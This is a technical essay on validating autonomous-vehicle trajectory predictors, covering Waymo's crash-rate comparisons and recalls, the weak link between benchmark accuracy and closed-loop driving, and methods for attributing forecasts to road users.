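| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
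| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Chance cannot explain differences this large, so any serious doubt must concern the benchmark. Its most debatable step is raising the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are not reported to police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. The figure for serious injuries has no such correction, but it is based on only three crashes, and Waymo leaves a crash out of this category while it waits for the police report. If three more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would be 90%.

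The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and old cars. It is the right comparison for judging whether Waymo's cars make a city's streets safer, but it is an easier standard than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo says it lacks the mileage data to calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers. It cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which found 90% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers in recent-model cars. Waymo hasn't adjusted for time of day, and none of its five locations gets much snow.

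Some outcomes are still too rare to compare. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven enough miles for a significant result. Its total is close to the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation, but that figure applies only if there are no deaths, and it is based on a national rate that includes freeways and country roads. Waymo also leaves freeways out of the comparison because it has not driven enough miles on them. It had 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, against an expected 13, but the difference is not significant. It lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would be expected to have had only about 1.9 over the same distance, and a fleet exactly as dangerous as them would have a 15% chance of having none.

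Outside evidence is more limited, but it agrees with Waymo's. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types among driverless cars and human drivers. This comparison needs no mileage data, so it covers every company that files crash reports. Its results are consistent with Waymo's large reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes, though a mix of types can't show how often crashes happen. Outsiders can't calculate crash rates for other companies. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that companies must report crashes but not miles, and that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage.

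### From a fleet's past to the next release

This is good evidence that Waymo's cars have been safer than human drivers on the streets where they have driven, but much weaker evidence about a trajectory predictor that has not yet been deployed. A company has to decide whether to begin public driving before it can build up a record like Waymo's 271 million miles. Waymo itself describes the comparison as "retrospective validation" and uses a separate safety case, made before deployment, to argue that a release is safe enough.

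The record also measures the whole car rather than the predictor alone. Vehicle-to-vehicle crashes at intersections, where forecasting other drivers matters a lot, show one of the largest reductions, with 15 injury crashes against 404 expected. A good predictor probably contributed, but so would keeping to the speed limit, braking early and never being distracted by a phone. A cautious planner can compensate for poor forecasts for years without any sign of it in the crash rate, much as Uber's operators may have done by braking for jaywalkers.

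The 271 million miles combine all of Waymo's software releases. Waymo points out that researchers also pool data when they study automatic emergency braking across several manufacturers. Pooling is reasonable for estimating the benefit so far, and the stability of the results gives it some support. An earlier study by Waymo researchers found an 80% reduction in injury crashes at 7.1 million miles, close to today's 82%. But no single release gets anything like the full mileage. Human drivers have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so showing that one release is no worse would take about 14 million miles without such a crash. For deaths, it would take 275 million miles without one. Waymo has usually replaced the release by then.

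New roads raise the same difficulty. Waymo now operates in 15 US cities (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*), while the comparison covers five locations. Good results in Phoenix and Los Angeles are a reason for optimism about a city with snow, but the formula $3/r$ does not account for miles driven elsewhere. Counting those miles requires judging that the new streets resemble the old ones in whatever way matters for the fault.

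### School buses

In the US, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. In autumn 2025 Waymo cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December and explained why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

The cars already had a feature for getting out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed "the method for predicting the intended behavior of other agents". After that change, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car moved off to clear the way. So a change in prediction contributed to the original fault, although Waymo does not say that any forecast path was wrong, or whether the new method was a neural network.

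The old feature had been harmless with the old predictions. Tests of the predictor alone could easily have missed the problem. Finding it before release would have required a closed-loop test with a stopped school bus, run long enough for the car to stop waiting.

The fault caused no collisions, so it did not appear in the injury statistics. Waymo found it by monitoring its cars in service. The first known event was on 22 September, about a week after the release reached most of the fleet, and police issued 12 related citations between 25 September and 14 November. Waymo decided on 30 October to send out a fix and, "following successful validation", installed it on every car between 5 and 17 November. The fix changed the planning priorities so that staying stopped for a school bus ranked above clearing the way.

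Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed the update made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. The Austin school district had documented 19 violations by then, and it told NHTSA that five of them happened in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Some of those cars may not have had the update yet, since the rollout took until 17 November. The rollout's timing can't explain the incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, which NTSB is investigating.

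On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ26006) into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the company's fix for school-bus safety violations was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the fix (Reuters, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Waymo replies that it has received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*).

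NHTSA's finding that most of the incidents it counted came after the fix does not show that the fix did nothing. The fault had about nine weeks to cause incidents before 17 November 2025, and there have been roughly 40 school weeks since. If there were 20 incidents before the fix and 30 after it, the weekly rate would have fallen by about two-thirds, and the rate per mile by more if the fleet grew. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that the total count is hidden in the public filing, so outsiders can't calculate the actual rates.

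Waymo's reply is better evidence than it may seem. Police issued 12 citations in about seven weeks, or 1.7 a week. About 20 school weeks have passed since March. By the same arithmetic as before, 20 weeks without a citation rule out a rate above 0.15 a week, which would be a fall of at least 91%. This assumes that the police are watching as closely as they were and that the cars still meet as many school buses. A citation also needs a witness or a camera, so incidents could have happened without one being issued.

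Both statements could be true. If the later incidents fell mostly between November 2025 and March 2026, then the November fix was inadequate and some later change worked. But Waymo validated the November fix before installing it, and confirming that a fix works is harder than finding a fault. At a tenth of the old citation rate, there would be 1.2 citations on average in seven weeks, with a 30% chance of none, so a fix that removed 90% of the fault could look the same over that period as one that removed all of it.

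### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo has had less success keeping its cars out of closed freeway lanes. In April 2026 six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put operational measures in place. Then on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. On 8 June Waymo decided to issue a recall. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June and had installed new software on every driverless car by 29 June.

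The new software did not end the problem. Recall documents described by Rivers list eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo updated the software again to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Three days later, three more cars entered lanes closed off with cones.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto reports that the department cited three cars that had entered a construction closure on Highway 101 and one that tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo said the Highway 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions, and also suspended freeway trips in its other markets. The ban will last until Waymo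 corrects the problems, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*.

On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls. One is for the closed lanes, and by the end of the month its only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. The other is for cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, a fault Waymo had already fixed with an update. The recall documents list 4,488 vehicles for each. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* notes that a press report gave 3,871, the number in the June recall.

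Nobody has publicly blamed the trajectory predictor for the freeway or hand-signal faults, or for the school-bus incidents that followed the fix. Waymo's explanation for the June recall points to perception and planning. But a company that changes a predictor has to validate the change in the same way, and the freeway case shows two weaknesses in counting miles.

The formula assumes independent failures, but cars that share software tend to fail together. The seven entries on one day in May are therefore closer to one observation than to seven. Clean miles cluster for the same reason. If the fleet meets no difficult closure for a month, every car records a month without failures.

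Miles are also a poor unit for measuring a fault that depends on a particular situation. The incidents in the November recall began on 1 October, more than three months after Waymo returned to freeways with its new software. An engineer checking the fix in September might have seen millions of freeway miles without an entry into a closed lane, but those miles would have been weak evidence if the cars had encountered few confusingly marked closures. Counting those closures would be better. If the old software entered one in every 200 of them, it would take about 600 correct responses in a row to show with 95% confidence that the new software does better, and 6,000 to show that it is ten times better. A company could wait for its fleet to encounter that many, or try to create them in simulation.

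## Benchmark accuracy against driving performance

Most published comparisons of trajectory predictors score forecasts against recorded driving rather than testing the predictors on the road or in simulation. The usual metric is minADE (minimum average displacement error), which counts only the closest of six predicted trajectories. A predictor can therefore score very well while giving a dangerous forecast.

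Suppose the ego vehicle follows another car at a distance of 20 metres, and both travel at 15 metres per second. The predictor outputs six modes for the car in front. In five of them, with a combined probability of 95%, the car keeps driving at slightly different speeds. In the sixth, with a probability of 5%, it brakes to a stop. The car then brakes to a stop in three seconds, almost exactly as in the sixth mode, so minADE is close to zero. But the other five modes put the car about 22 metres beyond where it stops. If the ego vehicle kept its speed because of those five modes, it would hit the car after 2.8 seconds.

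In practice the planner would receive new forecasts several times a second, and these would soon reflect the car's braking. Whether the ego vehicle then responds in time depends on the planner, the brakes and the gap between the vehicles, none of which affects minADE. A predictor that gave the braking mode a probability of 95% would get the same minADE, although it would have made the ego vehicle slow down at once.

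Some benchmarks add a penalty for this. *LMR* (2023) describes brier-minADE, which adds $(1-p)^2$ to the error, where $p$ is the probability of the closest mode. In the example this adds 0.90 metres. But the penalty cannot exceed 1 metre, and it is the same whether the neglected mode is a hard stop in front of the ego vehicle or a harmless turn into a driveway. Allowing more than six modes makes the problem worse. *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025) notes that a model that produces enough samples can reach a deceptively low error.

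### The dynamics gap

Even if benchmarks treated probabilities better, their recordings would still contain only the traffic that followed from one driver's choices. In use, the predictor also affects the traffic. For example, a predictor that expects others to cut in makes the ego vehicle hang back, and the larger gap makes them more likely to cut in. Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, call this difference between the recordings and actual use the dynamics gap.

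To measure its effect, they chose ten predictors, ranging from a constant-velocity model, which predicts that everyone will keep their current speed and direction, to transformers. They trained the predictors on nearly 60,000 scenarios from SUMMIT, a simulator of dense traffic on real-world maps, and then used them to drive an ego vehicle there. Because both steps used the same simulator, differences between simulated and real traffic can't explain any mismatch between accuracy and driving performance.

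Two of the ten predictors ran too slowly for use in driving, so the driving results cover eight. Each was tested in 50 scenarios per experiment, with two planners. RVO, the simpler planner, treats the forecasts as certain and looks only a short time ahead. DESPOT allows for uncertainty and for other road users' reactions. The measure of driving performance combined speed, smoothness and how often the ego vehicle came within a metre of another road user. It used these near misses instead of collisions because DESPOT rarely caused a collision.

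Error on the recorded data had no significant link to driving performance with either planner. With DESPOT, driving tended to be better with the less accurate predictors, though chance could explain that. The team also measured each predictor's error while the planner was using it to drive, and this error was much more closely related to performance. The changes they report imply that the correlation between error and performance went from about 0 to −0.77 with RVO and from 0.65 to −0.51 with DESPOT, where −1 would mean that lower error always went with better driving.

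With only eight predictors, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.71 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Only the RVO result meets that threshold, and Tran and colleagues call the DESPOT link unsatisfactory. They also write that the dynamics gap accounts for 77% of the mismatch with RVO. By the same method, using several modes instead of one accounts for 70%, so these percentages are not shares of a whole.

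Computing time also affected driving performance. With the DESPOT planner and the simulator running in real time, a constant-velocity predictor scored 0.753 for driving and took a thousandth of a second per forecast. HiVT, a transformer, took 24 times as long and scored 0.616. When the team slowed the simulator to give the planner 30 times as long to compute, HiVT's score rose to 0.753, but a constant-acceleration predictor still scored higher, at 0.779. The simulated road users follow a programmed motion model, which may favor simple predictors. The effect of delay is more credible, because a late forecast describes traffic that has already moved, and minADE does not measure that delay.

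### Fifty interactive scenes

Bouzidi and colleagues found a mismatch between prediction accuracy and driving performance even in simulations without the dynamics gap. The replayed traffic never reacts to the ego vehicle, so it moves the same way whichever predictor the vehicle uses.

The team selected 50 15-second scenes from the nuPlan dataset in which the ego vehicle and another road user were due at the same spot within about three seconds of each other, such as merges and pedestrian crossings. These scenes were much harder to forecast than typical traffic. Wayformer, a transformer and the most accurate predictor in the study, had a minADE of 0.50 metres on test scenes from its training datasets, 0.57 metres on nuPlan as a whole, and 0.87 metres during the simulated drives. Most of the increase therefore came with the interactive scenes, where the forecast matters most for avoiding a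 collision, and little came with the move to an unfamiliar dataset.

The table compares several predictors when used with two planners. The simple planner uses only the most probable mode, and the contingency planner plans for several. The driving score runs from 0 to 1 and combines collisions, progress, comfort and other measures.

| Predictor | minADE on familiar datasets | Simple planner: collisions | Simple planner: score | Contingency planner: collisions | Contingency planner: score |
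|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecast | 0 m | 12% | 0.746 | 2% | 0.881 |
| Wayformer | 0.50 m | 14% | 0.654 | 6% | 0.837 |
| MTR | 0.60 m | 12% | 0.697 | 8% | 0.818 |
| MTR-Mini | 0.64 m | 16% | 0.697 | 2% | 0.850 |
| Autobot | 0.60 m | 14% | 0.585 | 8% | 0.790 |
| Physics only | 2.23 to 3.89 m | 18% | 0.697 | 4% | 0.748 |

The team could give the planner a perfect forecast, the recorded future, because the traffic follows the recording whatever the ego vehicle does. Even with this forecast, the simple planner collided in six of the 50 scenes, so better forecasting could not have prevented those collisions. With this planner, a physics-only predictor matched MTR's driving score. The contingency planner reduced the collision rate for every predictor, from 10–18% to 2–8%. This is the study's most convincing result, because it doesn't depend on any single pair of predictors.

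MTR-Mini has 86% fewer parameters than MTR and is slightly less accurate, but it drove better with the contingency planner. Bouzidi and colleagues suggest that larger models may overfit to the benchmarks, but their evidence for this is thin. With the simple planner, the two models had the same score and MTR-Mini collided more often. Its advantage with the contingency planner was one collision in 50 scenes against MTR's four. Reliably distinguishing a true collision rate of 8% from one of 2% would take about 200 scenes per predictor. Even 50 scenes without a collision would rule out only rates above about 6%.

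Replayed traffic also distorts the collision counts. A driver who would have braked for the ego vehicle drives on in the replay, so some simulated collisions might not happen on a real road. The replay also can't show how others would respond to the ego vehicle's hesitation, which is the effect Tran and colleagues set out to measure.

### Forecasts that keep changing

Autobot is as accurate as MTR in the table but drove much worse with the simple planner. Bouzidi and colleagues think this is partly because its forecasts are unstable. They measure temporal consistency by comparing where two successive forecasts place a road user at the same future moment $\tau$, and dividing the distance by the road user's speed $v_t$:

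$$\mathrm{TC}=\frac{\lVert \hat{x}_{t}(\tau)-\hat{x}_{t+1}(\tau)\rVert}{v_t}.$$

Lower values mean steadier forecasts, and Autobot averaged 5.46 while MTR averaged 2.61. Autobot tends to give its modes similar probabilities, so small changes in the scene can change which one ranks first. A planner that uses only the top mode then has to keep replanning, and the car drives jerkily. Autobot came much closer to MTR with the contingency planner, which allows for several modes.

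Tran and colleagues also tested temporal consistency and found only a weak link to driving performance. Their choice of planners may explain the difference. RVO plans only a short time ahead, where successive forecasts can diverge less, and DESPOT already accounts for uncertainty. If so, an unstable predictor is mainly a problem for planners that commit to one forecast.

In an end-to-end model, the instability can affect the ego vehicle's own path. *Stabilizing Trajectory Outputs in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via SC-IMM Based Teacher Signals* (2026) points out that sudden changes in this path can destabilise the car, because a controller turns the path into steering and braking. Some developers now report consistency alongside accuracy. *ActWorld-JEPA* (2026), for example, gives a consistency figure of 1.04 metres for its planned path four seconds ahead, 0.15 metres lower than an earlier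 model's. But this figure comes from recorded scenes, so it doesn't show how the car would behave if it followed the changing path. For this reason, *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) argues for measuring consistency in closed loop.

Steady forecasts aren't necessarily good. In Bouzidi and colleagues' simulations, the physics-only predictors were the steadiest and the least accurate. A predictor should change its forecast when a road user does something new. *Mode Collapse Happens* (2025) proposes a consistency check that allows for this. The check is based only on which way round two road users pass each other, and a forecast can switch once as an acceptable correction but counts as inconsistent if it then switches back.

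### Waymo's case for open-loop scores

The best evidence that accuracy on recordings carries over to driving comes from Waymo. Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models of a single design, with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, on the company's 447,000 hours of human driving. Their largest training runs used more than 100 times as much computation as the smallest. As the computation $C$ grew, the minADE fell and the training error followed the curve $L(C)=aC^{b}+L_\infty$, where $b$ is negative and $L_\infty$ is a floor.

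For the closed-loop test, the team briefly retrained the models to plan a path for the ego vehicle along a given route. Each simulation lasted 30 seconds and mixed replayed traffic with learned road users, whose realism is a separate question. Every tenth of a second, the model generated 128 possible paths, and the car followed the one closest on average to all the others, with a bonus for progress. Some models drive more assertively than others, so the team adjusted each model's bonus until all had a similar balance between getting ahead of the human driver and falling behind. After this adjustment, the number of failed scenarios fell steadily as training computation increased.

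Baniodeh and colleagues cite Bouzidi's study among several that found no such link. They attribute this to the studies comparing models that differed in architecture, size and training objective, each of which can affect driving separately from accuracy. Waymo kept the design fixed and changed only the scale.

This probably explains part of the disagreement. Controlling for design makes the effect of accuracy easier to see, and Waymo's models covered a wide range of training budgets. But this doesn't explain the results for MTR and MTR-Mini, which share a design, yet their ranking reversed in the driving tests. Chance may be the better explanation there, given the small number of scenes.

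Waymo's result is weaker evidence about safety than it first appears. A scenario counts as a failure if the ego vehicle causes a collision, or if it travels much further or much less far along the route than the human driver did. Baniodeh and colleagues report only the combined total. The models learn by imitating human drivers, so better training should, almost by definition, bring their progress closer to a human's. The total could therefore fall even if the number of collisions stayed the same.

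The test also doesn't show that better forecasts of other road users make a car drive better. After retraining, each model produced a path only for the ego vehicle, and no separate planner used its forecasts of other road users. The result suggests that training on everyone's motion helps a network drive like a human. That is relevant to end-to-end models, but less relevant to a stand-alone predictor that supplies forecasts to a planner, as in the studies by Tran, Bouzidi and their colleagues.

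### Scoring safety instead of distance

Another approach keeps the recording but replaces the distance score. *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark of this kind for models that plan the ego vehicle's path. The model plans once from a recorded moment, and the program moves the ego vehicle along that path for four seconds among replayed traffic. It then computes

$$\mathrm{PDMS}=\mathrm{NC}\times\mathrm{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\mathrm{TTC}+5\,\mathrm{EP}+2\,\mathrm{C}}{12}.$$

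NC measures whether the car avoids at-fault collisions, and DAC measures whether it stays within the drivable area. TTC measures whether the car keeps a safe time to collision, EP measures its progress, and C measures its comfort. NC and DAC multiply the other terms, so a serious violation can reduce the score to zero. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) still classes this as an open-loop test, because the model is never exposed to the consequences of its plan.

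*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this score predicts closed-loop driving, using published results for eight models evaluated on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. The models ranked similarly on the two benchmarks, with a rank correlation of 0.90. For plain displacement error, the paper reports a correlation of −0.36 across seven models, but the figures in its table give −0.14. Neither value is distinguishable from zero.

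The collision score alone was a poor guide to closed-loop driving, with a correlation of only 0.45, compared with 0.83 for progress. This is partly because all eight models scored between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100 for avoiding collisions, so the score barely separated them. SafeDrive had the best results on all three safety components but came fifth of eight in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution, which they say brings penalties for slow driving, but their data give this explanation little support. SafeDrive made more progress in NAVSIM than two of the models that beat it in Bench2Drive, and they say the scoring protocol they used removes slow-driving penalties from the main score.

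A larger study gives firmer support to safety-aware scores. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) tested 83 planners, most of them variants of a few designs, in the nuPlan simulator. The closed-loop score was almost unrelated to displacement error but had a correlation of 0.83 with a NAVSIM-style score.

Adding a second stage, which tests how well a planner recovers from small errors, raised this to 0.89. This stage uses a set of situations, created in advance, in which the ego vehicle is somewhat to the side of, ahead of or behind where the human driver was after four seconds. The planner has to plan again from each one, and results count for more when the position is close to where the planner's first path would have taken the ego vehicle.

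For models that use cameras, Cao and colleagues generate images of the scene from these new positions. One such model scored 62.3 on real images and 61.0 on generated images of the same views, but only 44.2 on generated images from the shifted positions. Generating the images therefore lowered the score only slightly, and most of the drop came from placing the car where a human driver hadn't taken it. A single-stage test on recordings would not have revealed this weakness.

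However, this study compares one simulated score with another, and the two measure many of the same things. Cao and colleagues don't claim that either score predicts how a real car would drive.

Closed-loop scores can also be misleading. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Comfortably Stuck*, found that Bench2Drive's default controller often overrides a model's steering and aims for the next point on the route. When they turned this off on a ten-route subset, the driving score of the 2023 end-to-end model UniAD fell from 53 to 20, while that of another model, VAD, stayed at 52. A baseline that ignored all sensors and drove towards the route points at a constant 5 metres per second scored 49 under the default settings. UniAD was already last among Wang and colleagues' eight models, so lowering its score would not change their correlation, but Aghajanzadeh and colleagues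 did not test six of the other seven.

### Rare scenes and human ratings

NAVSIM-style scores are harder to apply in rare scenes. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) collected 4,021 clips of situations that make up less than 0.03% of Waymo's driving. To check a planned path for collisions, a program needs the position of every obstacle over time, which is impractical for something like a flock of birds. The score also penalises leaving the road, even when that is the best way to avoid a crash. Experts therefore rated three possible paths in each scene from 0 to 10, and a model scores well if its path is close to a highly rated one.

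In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 151 of these scenes. Annotators compared each model's path with an expert driver's and judged whether the model's path added a threat. Poutine had the lowest average displacement error, 2.44 metres, but its paths added a threat in 65% of scenes. RAP had the highest error, 2.62 metres, and added a threat in 51%. The expert ratings were no better a guide to safety, since even in the highest of ten rating bands, 40% of paths added a threat.

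The annotators looked for any plausible risk, and the list of 32 threats includes poor-quality driving, so these figures are not crash rates. But Poutine also did worse than RAP on collision threats alone (17% against 9%). Sun and colleagues found that among the paths of a single model, larger displacement tended to go with more danger, but the relationship weakened when they compared different models. This fits Waymo's explanation of why earlier studies found no link.

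### What an open-loop score can support

An open-loop score helps developers track one design through training, where lower error probably means better driving. It can also identify a clearly inadequate predictor. With the contingency planner in Bouzidi and colleagues' study, the driving score held up until the average error in simulation passed about 1.3 metres, and the physics-only predictors did worst. Developers can also break the score down by type of scene to find where the forecasts are weakest.

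Benchmark accuracy is a poor basis for choosing between leading predictors. Bouzidi and colleagues report that the top 20 entries on Waymo's public leaderboard are within 8 centimetres of one another in accuracy, and that the top 100 on the Argoverse 2 benchmark are within 15 centimetres. A company can learn almost nothing from differences this small about which predictor would make its car safer, especially since the planner may matter more.

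Safety-aware scores are better for comparing different designs, but the evidence for them so far comes from simulators. Guan and colleagues recommend treating these scores as proxies and combining at least one test on recorded driving with one closed-loop test in which the other traffic reacts. For a stand-alone predictor, the closed-loop test should use the actual car's planner and computing speed, since both changed the rankings in these studies. It also needs far more than 50 scenes to provide any evidence about rare collisions.

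## Which road users a predictor relies on

Two predictors can make the same correct forecast for different reasons. Suppose a car stops for a pedestrian on a street lined with parked cars. One predictor forecasts the stop because of the pedestrian, and the other because cars in its training data often stopped on streets with many parked cars. Both get the same minADE in this scene, but if the parked cars were gone, the second predictor might forecast that the car drives on.

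Researchers look for such differences in two main ways. Attribution methods estimate how much each input contributed to a forecast. Deletion tests remove road users from a recorded scene and measure how much the forecast changes.

### Shapley values

The most common attribution method for trajectory predictors uses Shapley values, which were developed in game theory to divide a payout fairly among players. Applied to a predictor, they usually divide its accuracy among its inputs.

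Suppose a car stops for two pedestrians, one near and one far. The forecast is off by 6 metres with neither pedestrian in the input, 1 metre with only the near one, 2 metres with only the far one, and 1 metre with both. Each pedestrian's Shapley value is the average reduction in error from adding that pedestrian, taken over both possible orders. The near pedestrian reduces the error by 5 metres when added first and by 1 metre when added second, which gives a value of 3 metres. The far pedestrian reduces it by 4 metres when added first and by nothing when added second, which gives 2 metres. The two values add up to the total improvement of 5 metres.

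Averaging over orders matters because neighbours can be redundant. Deleting only the far pedestrian from the full scene does not change the prediction, so that test alone would make her look irrelevant, even though the predictor relies on her when the near pedestrian is absent.

For $n$ inputs, let $v(S)$ be the accuracy when only the inputs in the set $S$ are present. The Shapley value of input $i$ is

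$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr),$$

where $N$ is the set of all inputs and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$. A scene with 20 neighbours has more than a million such sets, so researchers often sample random orders instead.

The result also depends on how the model behaves when inputs are missing. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) gives the example of a vehicle that turns right after reading a road sign showing a direction and a distance. If the vehicle follows only the direction, the direction gets all the credit. If it would also turn right on seeing only the distance, the two share the credit equally, even though the vehicle behaves the same way in both cases when it can read the whole sign.

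### How much predictors use neighbours at all

Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *You Mostly Walk Alone*, applied Shapley values to three predictors from 2020 and a strengthened version of one of them, Trajectron++. They removed a neighbour by cutting its link to the target, the road user whose path the network forecasts. They removed the target's own past by replacing it with that of a stationary road user. Their social interaction score is the Shapley value of the most helpful neighbour in each scene, averaged over scenes.

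On two pedestrian-heavy datasets and on nuScenes, a driving dataset from Boston and Singapore, the score was close to zero. A random road user inserted into the scene contributed about as much as the real neighbours did. Almost all the accuracy came from the target's own past, and removing every neighbour left Trajectron++'s minADE on nuScenes unchanged at 0.49. But on recordings of professional basketball, removing the other players and the ball raised its minADE by 36%. So these networks could learn interactions, but doing so would have improved their accuracy little on the standard datasets.

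Like any average error, these scores may hide a few scenes in which a neighbour mattered a great deal.

Newer predictors use neighbours more. *Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso and colleagues, 2026) found that MTR's minADE on Waymo's dataset rose from 0.70 to 0.89 metres when all neighbours were removed. But many individual neighbours made the forecasts worse. For QEANet, a predictor tested on nuScenes, the error was 1.12 metres without neighbours, 1.05 with all of them, and 0.96 with only those that helped, according to their Shapley values. Part of this last improvement comes from hindsight, because the team used the true future to pick the helpful neighbours. The error would probably have fallen even if each neighbour's effect were random.

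The team also trained five copies of QEANet on the same data from different random starting points. Agreement between the copies on which neighbours helped was little better than chance, although each copy gave consistent results when rerun. A company that retrains its predictor therefore can't assume that the new copy relies on the same road users as the old one.

### Why attention weights are not an explanation

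Some developers treat a transformer's attention weights, which the model already computes, as a measure of how much each road user influenced the forecast. *Towards Consistent and Explainable Motion Prediction using Heterogeneous Graph Attention* (2024) treats a high weight on a pedestrian as a sign that the forecast took the pedestrian into account. *GContextFormer* (2025) interprets its weights as showing which neighbour most influenced the prediction.

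A road user with a high attention weight can still contribute little to a layer's output, because the network multiplies each weight by that road user's value vector. Suppose a parked van gets a weight of 0.9 and a cyclist 0.1, but the relevant entry in the value vector is 0.01 for the van and 1 for the cyclist. The van then contributes 0.009 and the cyclist 0.1, about 11 times as much. Later layers can also discard what an earlier layer collected. After the first layer, the van's representation may also contain information about the cyclist, so a weight on the van may not refer to the van alone.

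*Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) illustrates the problem using number sequences, where the researchers know which earlier values each rule needs. The transformers also gave weight to other values, so the researchers used interventions to test which values mattered.

Attention weights can still be informative. In 84% of cases, *HUMOF* (2025), a model of how people move around objects, gave one of its three highest average weights to the object the person was interacting with, compared with 11% expected by chance. This shows that attention tends to fall on objects that matter to the person, but not that the forecast would change without them. To check that, one has to remove the object and run the model again.

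### The CausalAgents benchmark

Deleting road users is only informative if the tester knows which ones should matter. Roelofs, Sun and colleagues at Google and Waymo had people label these road users in the validation part of Waymo's public motion dataset (*Causal Agents*, 2022). Labellers watched 20-second recordings and marked every car, cyclist or pedestrian whose presence would influence a human driver in the ego vehicle's position, with instructions to mark any they were unsure about. Five people labelled each scene, and a single vote was enough to make a road user "causal". Of the causal road users, 24% had only one vote. Even with this generous rule, only 13% of road users in an average scene counted as causal.

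The labels cover only influences on the ego vehicle because the recordings come from its sensors. The predictors in this test therefore forecast the ego vehicle's path, as if it were any other car.

Let $X$ be the scene, $Y$ the ego vehicle's true path, and $f$ the true relationship between them. A deletion $\Delta X$ is non-causal if

$$f(X+\Delta X)=f(X)=Y,$$

which means that the ego vehicle would have driven the same way without the deleted road users. A predictor $\hat f$ is robust if $\hat f(X+\Delta X)=\hat f(X)$ for every such deletion. To measure departures from this, the team took the absolute change in minADE in each scene and averaged it over all scenes. They tried four kinds of deletion.

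| Deletion | Road users deleted | Average change in minADE |
|---|---|---|
| RemoveNoncausal | All that no labeller marked | 0.131 m |
| RemoveNoncausalEqual | A random selection of unmarked ones, as many as there are marked ones | 0.051 m |
| RemoveStatic | All that stay in place, such as parked cars | 0.089 m |
| RemoveCausal | All that at least one labeller marked | 0.145 m |

These figures are averages over six versions of three predictors: MultiPath++, which uses a recurrent network, and the transformers Wayformer and Scene Transformer. Deleting causal road users changed the forecasts almost three times as much as deleting an equal number of non-causal ones, so the predictors distinguished between them to some extent. But deleting all the non-causal road users changed the forecasts almost as much as deleting all the causal ones.

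Deleting all non-causal road users raised each version's average minADE by only 2% to 8%, because some forecasts got worse and others got better, and these changes partly cancelled out. The average absolute change was much larger, at 25% to 38% of the original error. Most changes were below 0.1 metres, but some exceeded 1 metre and a few reached 8 metres. In one scene, MultiPath++ forecast a right turn in the middle of a straight road after the non-causal road users were deleted.

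Roelofs and colleagues suggest that the networks may have overfitted to details such as the number of cars in a distant car park, or may have inferred where the road runs from the traffic instead of the map. The second possibility would explain the impossible right turn.

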